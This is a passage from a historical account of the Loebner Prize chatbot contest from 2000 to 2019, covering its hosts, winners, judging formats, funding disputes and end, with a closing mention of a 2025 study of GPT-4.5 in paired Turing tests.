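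James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth, brought the contest there in January 2000 because the date of Turing's prediction had arrived. Six programs and four humans took part, in conversations of about 15 minutes. The judges ranked all ten from most to least human and rated their responsiveness and "human quality". The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* reports that the judges' identifications were 91% accurate after five minutes and 93% after 15. Turing had predicted at most 70% accuracy after five minutes, so the programs fell well short. One of the most effective questions was what the letter M looks like upside down. Three of the four humans seemed like a computer to at least one judge.

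Richard Wallace of San Francisco wrote the winning program, ALICE. It worked much like ELIZA, but Wallace later counted more than 40,000 pairs of patterns and replies in it, compared with about 200 in ELIZA. ALICE did not store what the user had said earlier. When judges could raise any subject, a larger stock of replies made it more likely that the program had a suitable one. Wallace thought this was close to how people talk. "We engage in idle chat with no real purpose," he told the International Herald Tribune. ALICE won again in London the following year. Wallace also told Salon that the yearly prize had motivated him, which gives some support to Loebner's belief that a guaranteed award would attract entrants.

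The Dartmouth reported in October 1999 that the Science Museum in London would host the contest for at least 44 years unless someone won the grand prize sooner. The museum ended the agreement after one contest.

A company called the Institute of Mimetic Sciences hosted the 2002 contest in Atlanta. More than 40 programs entered, the most so far, and Salon could not determine how the organizers chose the eight finalists. Everyone Sundman interviewed called the event a fiasco. They complained of unclear rules and inconsistent judging, and the venue changed so late that most entrants learned where the contest was only after it had ended. Benji Adams, an entrant, wrote a 26-page memo about the contest.

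Loebner's part in the trouble is disputed. Robby Garner told Salon that the company and the Cambridge Center had wanted to hold the contest live on the internet, because most chatbots by then ran on websites. Loebner objected for about 15 minutes on the telephone when Garner proposed this, and the organizers compromised by admitting web-based programs only if they ran on site. In his 2003 letter Loebner said that he only made suggestions, which hosts "promptly ignored", and that the Atlanta contest would have been less disorganized if he had micromanaged it. Garner's account suggests that at least one of Loebner's suggestions influenced the organizers. Loebner had a reason to object, since a program with an outside connection could have a person typing its answers. In his 2009 chapter he advised organizers to keep every entry on an isolated computer.

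Sundman could find nobody who agreed with Loebner about his role. But he also noticed that each host started from scratch with a new committee, which could have caused confusion whatever Loebner did. Sundman joked that every host swore off the contest, but Loebner pointed out that Powers had offered to hold it in Australia a third time.

### The Cambridge Center tries to return the money

The Cambridge Center, which had accepted $125,000 from Loebner, was responsible for all these contests. Its executive director, Dwight Harshbarger, told Salon that the terms of the gift required the Center to make sure the contest took place and to hold the prize money until someone won it. The Center could keep the interest permanently. Harshbarger said it lacked the equipment and expertise to run a contest itself, so every year it had to find a host. Loebner thought one person could run the contest, and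 said he would hold it in his New York apartment if necessary.

In November 2002 the Center had not yet announced a host for the following year, and Loebner suspected there would be no contest. He had his lawyer tell the Center that unless it named a date and place by January 2, 2003, he would sue for the return of his money and run the prize himself.

Peter Farrow, the Center's lawyer, blamed Loebner for the loss of hosts and sponsors. He wrote to Loebner's lawyer that they had repeatedly agreed to take part and then withdrawn after seeing Loebner's website, where Loebner campaigned for the decriminalization of prostitution. Duke University had dropped out as a possible host for 2003. The Science Museum had officially said that the prize did not fit its long-range plans, but Farrow wrote that a museum representative had privately mentioned the website to Harshbarger. The Center was prepared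 to return the gift or transfer it to another non-profit of Loebner's choice. Salon dates this letter December 24, 2001, but Farrow almost certainly wrote it in December 2002, since he describes trouble at the 2002 contest and the search for a 2003 host, and he followed it up on January 4, 2003.

Loebner had another explanation for the museum's withdrawal. The prize's main supporter there, who had first contacted him, had moved to Australia. Loebner's advocacy had been on the website since 1995 or 1996, well before the museum agreed to host, and had not put off Flinders or Dartmouth. The argument is reasonable but assumes that the museum had looked at the site before signing. Farrow's version relies on an off-the-record remark reported second-hand. Both explanations could be true, since a museum that had lost the prize's main supporter would have had less reason to tolerate embarrassment.

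The Center wanted to return Loebner's $125,000, and Loebner was threatening to sue for it, but he told Salon he would not accept that sum alone. He wanted $375,000, with the other $250,000 to cover more than 13 years of expenses, time and lost interest, as well as the cost of setting up a new foundation for the prize. Farrow maintained that Loebner had made a completed gift and had no continuing contract with the Center.

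Despite the dispute, the University of Surrey held the contest in October 2003. Each program had nine tests, according to Shah (2009), and Juergen Pirner's Jabberwock won. Salon's articles and Loebner's letter appeared before then, during the dispute, and it remains unclear whether Loebner ever sued or what happened to the $125,000. In 2004, he began running the contest himself, as he had threatened to do.

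## Paired tests, AISB's stewardship and the last contest, 2004–2019

Loebner held the contest in his New York apartment in 2004 and 2005. Rollo Carpenter, a British programmer, won in 2005 with George, a character that ran on his chatbot Jabberwacky. According to a reader's comment on Grand Text Auto's announcement of the 2005 contest, it was the first that the programmers of all four finalists attended in person. Loebner liked having the programmers there, so he made attendance compulsory for 2006 and paid each finalist a stipend toward the trip.

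From 2006 the contest traveled again, mostly between British hosts.

| Year | Place | Winner | Program | Length of a paired test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Loebner's apartment, New York | Richard Wallace | ALICE | Over 20 minutes |
| 2005 | Loebner's apartment, New York | Rollo Carpenter | George | Over 20 minutes |
| 2006 | University College London | Rollo Carpenter | Joan | Over 20 minutes |
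| 2007 | New York | Robert Medeksza | Ultra Hal | Over 20 minutes |
| 2008 | University of Reading | Fred Roberts | Elbot | 5 minutes |
| 2009 | Interspeech conference, Brighton | David Levy | Do-Much-More | 5 minutes |
| 2010 | California State University, Los Angeles | Bruce Wilcox | Suzette | 25 minutes |
| 2011 | University of Exeter | Bruce Wilcox | Rosette | 25 minutes |
| 2012 | Bletchley Park | Mohan Embar | Chip Vivant | 25 minutes |
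| 2013 | Ulster University, Derry | Steve Worswick | Mitsuku | 25 minutes |
| 2014–2015 | Bletchley Park (AISB) | Bruce Wilcox | Rose | 25 minutes |
| 2016–2018 | Bletchley Park (AISB) | Steve Worswick | Mitsuku | 25 minutes |
| 2019 | Swansea University (AISB) | Steve Worswick | Mitsuku | No paired test |

### Two conversations at once

Until 2003, judges talked to one hidden partner at a time. From 2004, they used paired tests, in which each judge talked to a program and a human confederate at the same time and decided which was which. The Prize Committee had rejected paired tests in 1991 because a program's result would depend too much on the confederate it was paired with. The later contests addressed this by rotating the pairs. Four judges and four rounds give 16 pairings, enough for each of four programs to be paired once with each of four confederates. A dull confederate then helps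 every program equally, although it still makes the test easier for the programs as a group.

Shah, who worked on the 2006 and 2008 contests, noticed that the programs' scores were falling. In 2003 one judge had rated the winner "probably a human" after a five-minute conversation. The highest score any judge gave a program was 48 out of 100 in 2004 and 28 in 2006. Shah attributed the lower scores to the switch to paired tests. That could explain a drop after 2003 but not one between 2004 and 2006, since the contests in both years used pairs. In 2006 Loebner also had text sent to the judges character by character, which may have hurt the programs. The highest score of the year is weak evidence of a trend, because it reflects one judge's opinion of one conversation.

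### Reading, 2008

Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics professor, and Huma Shah organized the 2008 contest at the University of Reading. They thought programs were not ready for 20 minutes alongside a human, so they cut the paired test to five minutes, the length mentioned in Turing's prediction. They also opened a preliminary round to programs that ran on websites, which the contest normally excluded.

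Thirteen developers entered, 11 of them with web-based programs. In June and July more than a hundred judges aged 8 to 64 talked to the programs one at a time. The judges included experts, laypeople and non-native English speakers. One program invited them to ask whether an orange or the moon was larger. When a judge asked about a house and a mouse instead, the program did not answer correctly. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests*, report that the organizers invited six programs that had scored 50 or more for conversational ability. ALICE dropped out because it was not ready in time, according to IOL, which left five for the final on October 12.

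Elbot, by Fred Roberts, convinced three of its 12 judges (25%) that it was human. One more would have raised the rate to 33%, above the 30% in Turing's prediction. Twelve judges are too few to show whether Elbot's true rate was above or below 30%, since a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 5% to 57%. When a Guardian journalist pointed out how small the sample was, Shah replied that it was larger than the nine tests per program in 2003 and three times the four per program in 2004 to 2007.

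At least one of Elbot's three successes may also have depended partly on the confederate it was compared with. A judge from The Times took both Elbot and the runner-up, Eugene Goostman, for human when comparing them with a woman who was not a native English speaker. Shah saw nothing wrong with this, since Turing never required the humans to be native speakers.

Before the contest, Warwick had called it "a real possibility" that a machine would pass the Turing test at Reading. Afterwards, he said in IT Pro's *Boffins near to perfecting human/robot communication* that machines were at the stage of "fooling some of the people some of the time". In *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game*, Shah and Warwick (2010) accepted that no program had reached 30% but saw considerable improvement since ELIZA, because the new programs could recall and share information and talk about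 personal interests.

Three philosophers who had served as judges were much less impressed. In *Turing's Imitation Game*, Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli (2009) wrote that one or two questions were usually enough to expose a program. Luciano Floridi began one test by asking, "if we shake hands, whose hand am I holding?" The human partner, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, objected that the conversation should not mention bodily interactions. The program, Jabberwacky, replied with something about living in eternity. It did no better when Floridi asked how many CDs would fit in a jewelry box. Mariarosaria Taddeo asked simple logic questions, such as whether Oxford is north of London if London is south of Oxford.

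They blamed the programs' few successes on other judges, who had asked things like "are you a computer?" and "do you believe in God?" A judge learns nothing from a yes or no to either question, because both a person and a program can give that answer. With only about two and a half minutes for each partner, they argued, a judge should ask questions that require understanding and whose answers are as informative as possible. They also proposed running the contest like a chess tournament, with games ranging from seven hours down to a single question. They thought almost none of the programs they tested would pass even the one-question game.

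Floridi and his colleagues saw no reason to leave the judging to an untrained "man in the street". Shah, answering an academic who had made the same complaint, wanted everyone to have a say in machines they would one day live with. Turing's text supports her, because his prediction was about an average questioner. But expert judges are better at finding out whether a program understands anything, which is what the philosophers wanted to know. Shah also thought academics were inconsistent when they called the test meaningless and then agreed to be judges "just to show how 'poor' systems are".

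The philosophers also reported that judges could answer that one, both or neither of their partners was a machine. Matteo Turilli correctly identified a pair in which both were programs. Because a judge could call a program human without choosing it over a person, fooling a judge at Reading was somewhat easier than in a test where the judge must pick one of the two.

### Longer conversations and a panel of children

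Loebner chose the finalists for the 2009 contest in Brighton, as he had every year since 2004 except 2008. Shah noted that Loebner's rules for Brighton kept the five-minute limit but had judges talk to the two partners one after the other. From 2010, judges talked to both at the same time for 25 minutes.

But rotating partners could not stop a confederate from acting like a machine, and Bruce Wilcox's Suzette fooled a judge in 2010. According to AISB's newsletter (AISB, 2015), Suzette was helped by a judge who did a lot of cutting and pasting and by a confederate who was trying to win an informal prize for "least human human".

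In 2011, the University of Exeter added a second panel of judges, four pupils from a school in Torquay. The organizer, Ed Keedwell, had proposed a Turing test based on child development and wanted to see whether 12- to 14-year-olds would judge differently from adults. The pupils talked to the same four programs as the adults, in ten-minute rounds. The table gives each program's average rank, where 1 is the most human-like.

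| Program | Adult judges | Junior judges |
|---|---|---|
| Rosette | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Zoe | 2.25 | 2 |
| Chip Vivant | 3 | 2.75 |
| Tutor | 3.25 | 2 |

The children ranked Rosette, the adults' favorite, last and put the adults' last choice in a tie for first. Both panels still identified the program in every pair. Rosette had also come first in June, when 12 Exeter staff and students chose the finalists by voting on written answers, so its appeal to adults probably didn't depend on who was on the panel. The children may have disagreed because of their age, but they also had less than half as much time. With only four judges, one person can also move an average by as much as 0.75.

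Mohan Embar's Chip Vivant won in 2012 at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker during the Second World War. The program did little to pass for a person. It told one judge, "I can't deal with that syntactic variant yet." A spectator wrote on Shah's blog that the judges had found this approach warmer and, ironically, more human. Shah replied with transcript extracts in which a frustrated judge insulted the program.

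### AISB at Bletchley Park

AISB took over the contest in 2014, the society's fiftieth year, and planned to hold every final at Bletchley Park. Twenty programs entered that year, and four reached the final on November 15. The judges were a psychologist, two computer scientists and the television presenter James May. Each used a split screen, with a program on one side and a human on the other.

No program fooled a judge in any of the 16 paired tests. One of the confederates, the philosopher Yasemin Erden, said programs gave themselves away with questions like "do you prefer bananas or spanners?" (St Mary's University, 2014). Earlier that year, Eugene Goostman had fooled 33% of the judges in five-minute tests at a separate Royal Society event, and the media announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Eugene was not in the Bletchley final, so comparing the two results does not isolate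 the effect of conversation length, but they do show how much a claim to have passed depends on the rules used.

The contest still produced a clear winner. The University of Bedfordshire's *2014 Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the average ranks as 1 for Rose, 2.25 for Izar, 3.25 for Uberbot and 3.5 for Mitsuku. All four judges therefore ranked Rose first among the programs, though they all knew it was a program. The gap of 0.25 between Uberbot and Mitsuku amounts to one place on one judge's list. The judges ranked the programs only against each other, so Rose's average doesn't measure how close it came to passing.

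One of the four judges wrote in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* (2014) that a program had to convince three of them to win the silver medal. BBC News' *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* (2019) puts the threshold at half. The difference did not affect the 2014 result, because no judge was fooled that year.

Mitsuku, which came last in that final, won the four contests after Rose's second victory. Steve Worswick, a designer from Leeds, had worked on it for an hour or two a night for about ten years. He started from ALICE's patterns and replies and added around 250,000 more. Mitsuku had a store of facts about objects. If a user asked whether it could eat a tree, it looked up what trees are made of, found wood, and worked out that wood is not food. Most of its replies still came from matching patterns, as ALICE's did.

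### Twenty questions for a place in the final

To choose the finalists, AISB asked every entry the same 20 questions and gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 40. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) contains the answers from all 11 of that year's programs.

| Question | Program | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many letters are in the word "abracadabra"? | Mitsuku | There are 11 letters in abracadabra. | 2 |
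| How many letters are in the word "abracadabra"? | Aidan | 26 letters. | 0 |
| Where should one look for love? | Momo | Toronto. | 2 |
| Who said "I have a dream"? | Tutor | Sorry, I'm not sure who. | 2 |
| Who said "I have a dream"? | Momo | I don't know who. | 1 |
| Who said "I have a dream"? | Mitsuku | You just said that! | 1 |

An answer did not have to be correct or even informative, as long as a person could plausibly have given it. Tutor came first with 27 points, six of them for three replies that began with "Sorry". Mitsuku had 25, Uberbot 22 and Colombina 21. Arckon missed the final by one point. Tutor's and Momo's nearly identical answers about the dream speech also received marks one point apart.

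One question was what you hold when you shake hands, similar to one Floridi had asked ten years earlier. All four top programs scored zero on it. Uberbot answered with a joke about synchronized swimmers.

The list also included a pronoun exercise like the one in Dennett's rejected school figures. The last question described someone who had to go to the toilet during a film "because it was too long", and asked what was too long. Momo, which finished eighth, was the only program to answer that the film was too long. Under AISB's rules, a program could fail such an exercise and still come first.

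P. Dhondt, Arckon's programmer, explained in *Turing Test 2017 results* (2017) why his program lost points to the finalists. The finalists could often earn a point with a vague reply to a keyword, while Arckon composed each sentence itself and tended to make visible mistakes. That year several humans also answered the questions for comparison. When asked "Can you rephrase that?", every human managed it. Arckon, which had just said "I would test", replied "I would experiment", while the other programs gave stock replies such as "Of course I can rephrase that. I am very resourceful."

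AISB's one large technical change was to send judges whole messages instead of single characters, starting in 2017. It wanted entrants to concentrate on what their programs said rather than on imitating typing. Hutchens had asked for whole messages in 1996, and the contest had tried them at Surrey in 2003 and Reading in 2008 before going back to characters. After late changes to the new system's software, two of the four finalists did not respond for half of the 2017 contest, and Dhondt thought Mitsuku had won almost by forfeit.

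### Swansea and the end of the contest

Loebner died in December 2016. AISB held two more finals in the old format, but BBC News reported in September 2019 that without him the prize no longer had any funding. The contest had trouble attracting sponsors to Bletchley Park, where it occupied two side rooms and had no publicity. Worswick told the BBC that the audience was usually "little old ladies on a day out" who would rather reminisce about the war.

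Early in 2019 the organizer, Andrew Martin, posted his plans on a chatbot forum in *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)*. He called the traditional contest "unsustainable" because it now needed sponsors and could not attract them at a venue with so little public exposure. Entrants had also complained about the rules and the software, and the final had become a meeting of the same few people and programs. Martin proposed an exhibition with no compulsory competitive rounds, open to chatbots built for a single task. He preferred to spend the money on travel awards so that more developers could come.

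Several entrants welcomed the plan, but others wanted to keep the competition. Robby Garner, a former winner, thought the contest had gone wrong earlier, when it started picking finalists with 20 questions and using experts and journalists as judges. He wanted ordinary people on the panel, as Shah had.

The exhibition ran at Swansea University from September 12 to 15, alongside art and workshops for more than 200 schoolchildren. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) reported 17 chatbots and over 300 visitors. Mitsuku won both awards, for the most human-like chatbot and the best overall, giving Worswick his fifth Loebner Prize.

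Accounts of the voting differ. BBC News wrote just before the event that the public would replace the panel of judges, but Martin had promised that a panel would award the prizes. Neither the university's report nor the one from AISB (2019) explains who voted. Later accounts mention both the public and a selected jury, which would reconcile the two plans. The contest was no longer a Turing test, because there were no confederates and visitors knew they were talking to programs.

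Nobody has held the contest since. No one seems to have formally announced its end, but by late 2020 the press was calling it defunct. The last contest took place less than three years after Loebner's death. The immediate reason it ended was a lack of money, and it had few allies who might have provided more. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and twice a judge, told the BBC that academics had shown little interest in the contest and big technology companies had shown none. The closest it came to a corporate entry was in 2013, when somebody unofficially entered Apple's Siri, which finished fourteenth.

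On the forum, one entrant had asked Martin what would happen to the solid gold medal if nobody could win it anymore. It is unclear what became of the medal or the $100,000.

### Language models in paired tests

Language models have since succeeded in short paired tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk to a human and a program at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a human-like character, 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen compared this rate with chance, or 50%, which is close to the Loebner rule of fooling half the judges. Their judges had as much time as those at Reading, but a fifth as much as those at Bletchley Park. They also took ELIZA for the human 23% of the time, nearly as often as judges chose Elbot in 2008.
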